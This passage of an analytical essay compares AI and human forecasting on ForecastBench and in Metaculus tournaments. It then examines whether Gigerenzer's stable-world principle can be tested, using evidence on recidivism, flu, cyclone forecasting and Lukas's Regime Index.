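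### Does learning from the past confine a model to it?

Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, as the forecaster de Neufville notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). Nobody had solved these problems before, so the answers were not in the training data. Felin and Holweg write that a language model "cannot go beyond the realms covered by the inputs" and is unable to solve new problems. The mathematical results refute this claim if it means that a model can only repeat or blend what it has read.

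Mathematics, however, is a favourable case for AI. A theorem follows from axioms, so finding a proof requires no new observations, and a computer can check every step. By contrast, nobody could have deduced a working aeroplane from LeConte's figures on birds. The Wright brothers studied Lilienthal's data but also had to build and test machines.

Felin and Holweg's stronger point is therefore about experiments, which a model that only answers questions from its training data can't run. Agents can run them, and the best ones now learn the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and watching the results. Their inputs then include observations that no person ever wrote down. These games are much simpler than aircraft design, but they show that training on past text doesn't by itself rule out learning from experiments.

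Discovery also probably does not require a belief that goes against the evidence. Suppose an inventor gives her flying machine only a 5% chance of working. If an attempt costs $1,000 and success would be worth $100,000, her expected gain is 0.05 × 100,000 − 1,000 = $4,000. She should try, even though she expects to fail. An AI system whose beliefs match the evidence could make the same choice.

Felin and Holweg admit that they chose the example of powered flight "opportunistically". It shows that a few people were right when most experts were wrong. But Langley believed in flight as firmly as the Wright brothers did, and his machine failed. LeConte, Kelvin and Newcomb were among the human experts who reasoned from past data in the way Felin and Holweg attribute to machines. Showing that people generally judge better than AI would require also counting the inventors whose theories defied the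 evidence and led nowhere.

### ForecastBench and the Brier score

Forecasting contests provide a more systematic comparison. They have to use events that haven't happened yet, because a model may have been trained on the answers to older questions. The forecasting site Metaculus says in its review *AI forecasting in 2026* that telling a model to ignore that information doesn't work well, and it distrusts several claims of superhuman forecasting for this reason.

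ForecastBench is an ongoing forecasting test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The other half are market questions from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where people already bet on or forecast the answers. One market question was whether Ukraine would hold a presidential election before a ceasefire with Russia.

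The main measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an election an 80% chance of taking place and it does, she scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it doesn't, she scores (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

ForecastBench now converts the average Brier score, B, into an index:

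index = 100 × (1 − √B).

On this index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 50. Suppose a forecaster gives ten events an 80% chance each and eight of them happen. Her average Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16, so her index is only 60, although her probabilities were exactly right. An index in the 60s may therefore reflect unpredictable events as much as a lack of skill.

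*Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in a live forecasting tournament in 2023, GPT-4 did not do significantly better than answering 50% to every question. The table compares later AI systems with the public and with superforecasters, Tetlock's name for people with an exceptional forecasting record.

| Date | Measure | Superforecasters | Best AI | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Brier score, all questions | 0.096 | about the public's level | 0.121 |
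| October 2025 | Brier score adjusted for difficulty, all questions | 0.081 | 0.101 | worse than the best AI |
| April 2026 | Index, market questions | 80.3 | 75.8 | not given |
| August 2026 | Index, market questions | 75.6 | 76.6 | not given |
| October 2026 | Index, all questions | 68.9 | 68.8 | 62.8 |

The October 2025 figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, which projected that AI would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026. It happened slightly sooner. By July 2026, the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The October 2026 figures come from Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), which adds that ordinary language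 models without special preparation score just over 61, slightly below the public.

A serious weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions once, in July 2024, while the leading AI systems answered different questions much later. The institute adjusts for difficulty but warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 although their forecasts hadn't changed, because the scale depends on the whole pool of questions, which got harder.

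Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the superforecasters had many questions and little time, and didn't work in teams, where they forecast best. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but its objections are reasonable. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

### Professionals against bots

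Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by giving professional forecasters and bots (AI forecasting programs) the same questions in the same season. Ten professionals compete against the ten best bots, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The questions can be yes-or-no, multiple-choice or numerical (for example, how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026).

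In the table, a negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, a score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the actual outcome a 41% probability when the professionals gave it 50%.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | yes |
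| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

The bots made no clear progress for a year, then almost caught up with the professionals. Individual professionals still do better than individual bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. Since the two teams were about equal, the bots seem to gain more than the professionals from pooling their forecasts. In spring the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on the other two types, but Metaculus warns that these samples were small.

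Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest with about fifty questions a season. People took the first two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that Metaculus forecasters then gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. De Neufville reports that on 20 August bots held five of the top ten places, including first.

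De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks that hard-to-explain judgment matters less than he had believed, because people often use it in place of research that would take too long. For one question, the company's bot read the Ethiopian election board's results in Amharic. For another, it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans.

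Much of the bots' success seems to come from looking things up. In one live test described in *AI forecasting in 2026*, taking away a bot's search tool made its Brier score 3.6 times as high (higher is worse). A bot that reads this morning's news has access to the same recent information as a person, although Warren Hatch of Good Judgment has said that machines are "backward looking by definition".

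### How much of the judgment comes from people?

On ForecastBench's market questions, AI systems also get help from human judgment, because their instructions include the market's probability from ten days before the forecast is due. The superforecasters saw a market probability too. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated how well a forecaster would do by just repeating the market's probability.

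| Forecaster | Index, market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's plain language models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price, repeated unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

When the plain models weren't given the price, they did little better than answering 50% every time. When they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 were significantly worse than the price. Cassi AI and the superforecasters were significantly better than the price when Dominus tested each on its own, but no set was after he corrected for the number of tests.

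AI systems now bet on these markets too, but for most of ForecastBench's history the market price has mainly reflected what people thought. Most AI systems have therefore not shown that they can judge one-off events without relying on people's forecasts, even where their scores look respectable. The Metaculus results are better evidence of independent judgment, since the bots couldn't see the professionals' forecasts.

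### Do these questions test radical uncertainty?

By Gigerenzer's definitions, most forecasting questions involve ambiguity rather than uncertainty, because the question writer has already listed the possible answers and the forecaster lacks only their probabilities. In Savage's terms, the writer has built a small world. For example, "Will Ukraine hold an election before a ceasefire?" can only be answered yes or no, whatever else happens in the war.

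A coup, a sudden peace offer or something nobody has imagined could still decide whether the election takes place. A forecaster who allows for such surprises will score better over many questions than one who doesn't, even without being able to name them. So these contests test whether people know how confident to be when the list of causes is incomplete, which is part of what they need under radical uncertainty. They don't test whether anyone would have thought to ask about the election.

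The questions may also contain few surprises. Dominus found that half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%. In its standard instructions, Metaculus tells its own bots to give extra weight to the status quo, "since the world changes slowly most of the time". That is close to the recency heuristic and works well when most things stay the same. A forecaster could therefore have a high average score despite poor forecasts in the few cases where a lot changed.

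A low score isn't evidence of radical uncertainty either. *WorldCup Arena* (2026) had six language models forecast all 104 matches of a World Cup as it took place, using the results so far. The models scored 20 to 44 points higher on questions about the tournament as a whole than on single matches. A single match can be hard to predict even though it has only a few possible results, because one lucky goal can decide it.

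Equal scores are also hard to interpret because they may mean only that both sides have reached a limit. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They think people are already close to the best possible accuracy and that the remaining error is due to chance. The results so far fit their prediction, but it would be wrong if bots pulled clearly ahead over the next year or two.

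### New events, new questions and decisions

AI progress is one of the few subjects on which forecasters have faced events with no close precedent. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in summer 2026 the top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. AI has since solved at least one of these seven mathematical problems. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. But Alexander says that both kinds of forecaster have underestimated AI progress every year. If so, neither people nor AI had an advantage over the other when the past was a poor guide.

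Specialists may do better when events have no precedent. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI experts have sometimes predicted AI progress more accurately than superforecasters. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

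Choosing which questions to ask is closer to what Kay and King have in mind. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that relied on data that didn't exist, had ambiguous conditions for a "yes", or missed the political context that would make the answer useful. The trials are weak evidence because they were informal and the company sells human forecasting. AI systems already do a limited version of this work. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones and searches for answers to each. But a person has set the main question, and it is harder to notice an important question that nobody has asked.

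Business and policy decisions depend on another kind of question, about what would happen if someone acted. Suppose a company wants to know whether opening shops in a new city would raise its profits. Even if companies that expand usually become more profitable, the expansion may not be the cause, because many companies expand when business is already going well. Felin and Holweg are right that answering such questions takes a theory of cause and effect as well as a record of what usually happens.

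AI seems to be weaker than people at judging events that have no precedent. About a year before Alexander's article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if some other event does. Experts told Alexander that AI had probably improved since, but was still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is now testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on, which they can't do with a real company.

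That would test predictions about the effects of a decision, but a manager also has to think of the options and carry one out. The AI agents that launched 15 real online businesses lost money on all of them. No human group did the same task, so it is hard to say how people would have done.

### The record of human experts

Most people, including most experts, forecast much worse than superforecasters. In the 1980s, Tetlock began collecting political and economic predictions from specialists. He found the predictions barely more accurate than those of "dart-throwing chimps", as Harford recounts. In his 2005 book on the project, Tetlock also reported that crude rules, such as assuming a recent trend would continue, beat the experts.

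Results from other fields are similar. Human judgment did no better than statistical methods in the second M competition, and people betting on flu did worse than simple baselines. According to the stable-world principle, human judgment should be competitive in changing environments like these.

Gigerenzer can reply that the simple rules won, as he would have predicted, and that wise people use such rules. But then the human advantage is knowing which rule to use, and a computer can apply the rule once somebody has chosen it. His claim is also about human intelligence in general, while the best evidence for human skill comes from a small group selected for forecasting well. On ForecastBench, the public is about six points behind both that group and the best AI.

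Tetlock's results count less against Kay and King. He asked experts for predictions he could score, whereas Kay and King think experts should often refuse to give such predictions and explain the situation instead. An expert might be poor at estimating the chance of a coup but good at seeing what a government should prepare for, a skill that contests scoring probabilities can't measure.

### When people and AI do better together

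A simple way to combine a person with an AI system is to average their forecasts. Let B_P and B_A be the average Brier scores of the person and the AI, and let D be the average squared difference between their forecasts. The Brier score of the averaged forecasts is

(B_P + B_A)/2 − D/4.

Suppose the person gives an event a 60% chance, the AI gives it 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, and D is 0.3² = 0.09. The formula gives 0.085 − 0.0225 = 0.0625, which is the score of their average forecast, 75%. On this question the AI would have done better alone.

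Averaging a person's forecasts with an AI's beats both only if D, the mean squared difference between their forecasts, is more than twice the gap between their Brier scores. If both score 0.10, any disagreement makes the average better than either. If the person scores 0.12 and the AI 0.10, D has to exceed 0.04, so their forecasts must typically differ by more than 20 percentage points. Averaging should therefore help most when people and AI are about equally good and make different mistakes. If they read the same news and see the same market price, they may not disagree enough.

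*AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. An earlier version of GPT-4 had forecast poorly on its own in a different tournament, so the combination probably beat both the people and the model. But when ForecastBench's plain language models were given the market price, their forecasts were on average less accurate than the price alone.

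People can wrongly overrule a good AI forecast. In the Austin school bus case, the Waymo correctly stopped, then drove on because a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. A person who can overrule an AI system improves its decisions only if she tends to step in when it is wrong.

Adding more AI forecasts doesn't always help either. In Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the ten best bots together almost matched the professionals, but the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The weaker bots' errors outweighed any benefit from combining different forecasts.

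The professionals in these tournaments also use language models, so their scores partly measure what people and AI can do together. In Q2 2025 the professionals were well ahead of the best bots. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from chance, so people may now add very little on this kind of question.

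## Can the stable-world principle be proved wrong?

The stable-world principle can be proved wrong only if someone decides which domains are stable before seeing which methods succeed in them. Otherwise the principle is circular. When a complex algorithm does well at translation, a supporter can say that languages change slowly. If it had done badly, the same supporter could have said that no fixed rules determine the correct translation. Because the supporter can explain either result, neither is evidence for the principle.

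### Domains with a disputed label

If the success of machine translation counts as evidence for the principle, then complex algorithms can excel at problems that aren't well-defined, and Gigerenzer's condition that a problem be well-defined is unnecessary.

Open conversation is a harder case for the principle. A user can ask a chatbot about a recipe, then about a dispute with a landlord. This is a large world by Gigerenzer's definition, because nobody can list the possible topics or the consequences of each answer. Yet language models do far better than simple programs such as ELIZA, which in the 1960s kept conversations going by turning people's statements into questions. A supporter could reply that grammar and common knowledge stay much the same whatever the topic, or that the principle is about predicting events, not producing text. Both replies are reasonable, but they narrow the principle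 after the result is known.

Weather follows fixed physical laws, but it is chaotic, so tiny errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow quickly. Suppose the error in a storm's predicted position starts at 50 km and doubles every two days, and a forecast is useful until the error reaches 400 km. The forecast is then useful for six days. Halving the initial error adds only two more days, and a useful 30-day forecast would require an initial error about 4,000 times smaller. So weather is stable if "stable" refers to the laws, but a hurricane that strengthens overnight looks like the kind of surprise Gigerenzer has in mind.

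Complex algorithms have done very well at forecasting cyclones. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that the company trained a model on nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and records of almost 5,000 storms. On storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. According to the *Peer Review File, Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, one of *Nature*'s reviewers had independently checked the model's live forecasts and found that it predicted storm strength better than existing models.

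DeepMind's model has also beaten official forecasts, though accounts of 2025 differ. The National Hurricane Center (2026) reported that its own Atlantic track forecasts generally beat most models that year, but that DeepMind's was slightly better at short range. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, writes that DeepMind's model was ahead at most ranges. In 2026, through 6 September, its five-day track forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific were up to 30% more accurate than the official ones, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as accurate. Meszaros (2026) reports in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* that when Hurricane Isaias approached in October, conventional models first predicted landfall in southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's predicted it in the western Florida Panhandle,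 where the storm came ashore.

None of this compares a complex method with a simple one, because the official forecasters use many computer models, including DeepMind's since 2025. Lowry adds that the forecasters knowingly give up some accuracy to avoid forecasts that jump around every six hours, because people have to plan evacuations.

In 2025 the European weather centre's AI model predicted storms' paths about as well as DeepMind's, but Lowry reports that it predicted their strength worse than a simple forecast based on past averages. Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, explain that AI weather models persistently underestimate how strong storms are. Their correction cut the model's error on strength to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The atmosphere was equally stable for both tasks, so stability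 can't explain why the model predicted paths well but predicted strength worse than a simple forecast.

### Gigerenzer's defence

Gigerenzer presents the principle more cautiously than this criticism suggests. In his 2023 article, he uses it to give a "preliminary definition" of the problems for which algorithms based on human psychology are useful, and to hypothesize that such algorithms reach their limits on well-defined tasks with stable rules. He acknowledges Tetris as an exception, but each such exception makes it less clear what the principle rules out.

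A better defence is that he labelled some domains before the decisive results came in. In 2023 he wrote that "flu viruses do not create a stable situation", more than two years before programs written by AI produced the most accurate flu forecasts of the 2025–26 winter. He didn't choose the label to suit that result, so the result is fair evidence against the bolder reading, in which complex algorithms lose their advantage on unstable problems. He also predicted that driverless cars would need restricted areas, and so far that has held.

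The same article contains evidence that stability isn't the only thing that matters. In one study of flu forecasting, none of the models tested, including a neural network and a random forest, beat the recency heuristic one or two weeks ahead. The neural network did best at three or four weeks, even though the virus was no more stable at the longer horizon. A second study covered February 2021 to May 2022, when COVID-19 disrupted the usual spread of flu. Exponential smoothing predicted best, and none of the more complex models consistently beat recency. This fits the principle well, because the disruption was large and nothing in earlier flu seasons resembled it.

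### When simple and complex models tie

Gigerenzer's claim that simple algorithms typically predict human behaviour as well as complex ones is testable, because a complex model that clearly predicted better would contradict it.

His main example is recidivism. American courts have consulted a commercial program called COMPAS about more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables but predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lukas cites a comparison in which COMPAS and a rule with two variables, age and prior crimes, both scored 0.65. A score of 0.5 on this scale, which he also used for deaths in intensive care, is no better than guessing.

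A related study predicted whether defendants would miss a court date, using 165,000 cases with 64 facts about each defendant. Its authors used statistical software to select the most useful facts and estimate their weights, then rounded the weights to whole numbers. Only two facts remained:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 20 | 3 |
| Aged 21 to 30 | 2 |
| Aged 31 to 50 | 1 |
| Missed one earlier court date | 2 |
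| Missed two or more | 3 |

The rule recommends releasing defendants who score below 3.5 points. A 25-year-old who has never missed a court date scores 2 and would be released, while one who has missed a court date scores 4 and would face bail. According to Gigerenzer, this rule did better than human judges and matched machine-learning models that used all 64 facts.

In the Fragile Families Challenge, researchers competed to predict how the lives of children and their families would turn out, using data collected over many years. In *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) find little evidence that complex models beat simple ones that use a few of the most important variables, either in this challenge or in predicting recidivism.

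Gigerenzer expected these ties, but weak predictors could produce them even in a world that never changes. The score is 0.65 with either 2 variables or more than 130, which suggests that every reasonable model soon reaches the same low maximum.

### An attempt to measure stability

Lukas, the critic of continual learning, has made the fullest attempt to turn the principle into something measurable. *Epistemic Compression* proposes a Regime Index with five indicators. Each adds 0 points if the domain is stable in that respect, 1 if it is not, and 0.5 if it is in between.

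| Indicator | Adds a point if |
|---|---|
| Stability over time | relationships in the data weaken within two to five years |
| Stability across places | models need retraining to work at another institution |
| Amount of data | there are fewer than 100 cases for each dimension of the problem |
| Quality of the outcome data | the recorded outcome is subjective or a stand-in for the real one |
| Causal knowledge | causes are unknown or disputed |

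Modellers should prefer simple models if the total is 3 or more, and can safely use complex ones if it is 1 or less. A total in between needs a direct comparison. A domain that changes over time can't count as stable, however low its total.

Lukas also defines a data half-life, the time it takes a model to lose half of its initial advantage over a naive forecast. His rough estimates are less than a year for fraud, about two years for credit scoring, three for deaths in intensive care and more than 100 for protein structure. The half-life limits how much useful data anyone can collect. If an intensive care unit records 7,000 stays a year and the data remain useful for three years, a model can learn from about 21,000 stays. By Lukas's own rule, a problem with 12 relevant variables needs only about 1,200. He grants that 21,000 looks like enough, but says that changing conditions make the requirement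 much higher. He doesn't calculate how much higher, so the half-life does not yet show that complex models must fail in intensive care.

He applied the index to 15 domains and found that it indicated the better type of model in 13. Five of the 15 domains were stable (protein structure, weather, image recognition, board games and translation), and complex models performed better in all five. Simple models performed better in eight of the ten unstable domains.

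This evidence is weaker than it looks. Lukas chose the domains himself and calls the synthesis exploratory. He included the five stable ones partly to confirm that the index produces sensible results, so their agreement was almost guaranteed. No domain had a total between 1 and 3, where the index would have been most useful. The "simple" methods in the stable group also include Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, and conventional weather models, which run on supercomputers.

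More importantly, he counted a simple model as the winner in unstable domains if its performance declined less, even when the complex model was still more accurate. The table shows the scores he gives for changed conditions, where higher is better.

| Unstable domain | Simple | Complex | Lukas's winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in intensive care | 0.716 | 0.740 | simple |
| Hospital readmission | 0.68 | 0.65 | simple |
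| Sepsis | 0.74 | 0.63 | simple |
| Loan default | 0.674 | 0.671 | simple |
| Recidivism | 0.65 | 0.65 | simple |
| Income | 0.80 | 0.88 | complex |
| Stock returns | 0.89 | 0.54 | simple |
| Cancer gene expression | 0.69 | 0.62 | simple |
| Economic forecasting | 0.82 | 0.78 | simple |
| Psychiatric deterioration | 0.71 | 0.73 | complex |

If the higher score wins, simple models win six domains, complex models win three, and recidivism is a tie. If each type were equally likely to win, simple models would win at least six of the nine untied domains about a quarter of the time. Lukas also applied his criterion unevenly. The complex model scored about 0.02 higher in both intensive care and psychiatry, but he counted intensive care as a win for the simple model and psychiatry as a win for the complex one.

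The intensive care figures above are each model's worst result. The neural network also scored higher in the final period, 0.760 to 0.739, so a hospital that wanted the most accurate predictions should have chosen it.

Lukas's comparison on loans is better evidence for simple models. He trained several models on 75,088 loans from 2011 and 2012 and tested them on 668,651 loans from 2015 and 2016. The most complex, a transformer, fell from 0.720 to 0.681. A regression with eight variables improved by 0.020, to at least 0.694, so it was more accurate than the transformer on the later loans. A method based on decision trees, of intermediate complexity, lost 0.020. Lukas says it started at about the same level as the transformer, so it must have ended near 0.70, roughly level with the regression. But one of the regression's eight variables was the interest rate, which lenders normally set according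 to their own estimate of the risk, so the regression probably relied in part on the output of a more complex model.

The index is also partly circular, because two of its indicators depend partly on how well models perform. In his scorecard, relationships count as unstable if a model's score drops by more than 0.05 over two to five years. In intensive care, the network's score dropped by 0.194 while the regression's rose slightly, so the domain is unstable by the network's score but stable by the regression's. None of the loan models whose decline he reports lost as much as 0.05, yet he treats loans as unstable. Elsewhere he uses a better criterion, documented evidence that the process itself has changed, such as new clinical guidelines.

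Lukas explains away one of his two exceptions just as the objection describes. He suggests that the psychiatric model succeeded by exploiting quirks in one hospital's records and would probably fail elsewhere. He may be right, but he then writes that "these exceptions reinforce our claim". If a complex model's success in an unstable domain reinforces the claim, it is hard to see what could weaken it.

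To his credit, he says he would be proved wrong if foundation models consistently beat simple medical scores in forward-looking trials by 2031. He makes a less strict forecast for 2029, that such models will "often fail" to beat simple scores by at least 0.05, and he doesn't specify how often.

### When is a simple model the right one?

*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, by Dubova and 14 colleagues including Gigerenzer, gives a different answer from the stable-world principle. It argues that a simple model predicts well when its simplifying assumptions are right and badly when they are wrong. The recency heuristic's assumption, for instance, suits a lasting jump but not exponential growth, though the world is changing in both cases.

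They also distinguish two meanings of simplicity. A simple model can have few components, such as variables or causes, or it can be inflexible, meaning that it fits only a narrow range of possible data. The two often but not always go together. Quantum electrodynamics, the physical theory of light and electrons, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is inflexible. A test of the stable-world principle could therefore give different answers depending on which meaning the researchers choose.

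Dubova and colleagues also give an example of a very flexible model that avoids overfitting. When noisy data come from a polynomial of degree 3, a polynomial of degree 20 predicts badly, but one of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as one of degree 3. They leave open how well such models predict in entirely new settings, the case that matters most to Gigerenzer.

Simple models can also come from complex ones. Researchers sometimes train a large model and then compress what it learned into a small one, which can be just as accurate. A small model trained directly on the same data often does worse. If a compressed model won a contest in an unstable domain, supporters and critics of the principle could both count the result as evidence for their view.

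### A fairer test

A test that avoids these problems would have five steps:

1. Independent judges score the stability of, say, 40 domains before anyone compares models. They use documented changes in the process, such as new laws or new strains of a virus, and ignore how well any model has done.
2. The researchers fix what counts as complex. Counting parameters won't do, since a model with thousands of them can behave like a simple average. The safest course is to list the methods on each side by name.
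3. They include strong simple methods, such as recency, exponential smoothing and tallying, and give both sides the same information.
4. They test every method twice, once on randomly held-back cases from the training period and once on later cases.
5. They publish in advance the result that would refute the principle.

The two tests in the fourth step would distinguish instability from the other reasons for a tie. Suppose the researchers measure how much smaller the complex method's errors are than the best simple method's.

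| Advantage in the same period | Advantage later | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | Change removed the advantage, as Gigerenzer would expect |
| 0% | 0% | Weak predictors or scarce data, whether or not the world changed |
| 10% | 10% | The complex method coped with the change |

The recidivism studies could belong in either of the first two rows, and the published ties don't reveal which.

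The stable and unstable domains should also have similar amounts of data and noise. Otherwise, a difference between the two groups might have nothing to do with stability. In the M5 competition, for example, the best methods' advantage nearly disappeared for individual products because their sales were noisy.

The bolder reading could count as refuted if complex methods cut errors on later data by at least 5% in 15 of 20 unstable domains. If complex and simple methods were equally good, that would happen by luck at most about 2% of the time. It would also be damaging if complex methods had the same average advantage in stable and unstable domains, because stability would then be a poor guide to when complexity is worthwhile, whatever the size of the advantage.
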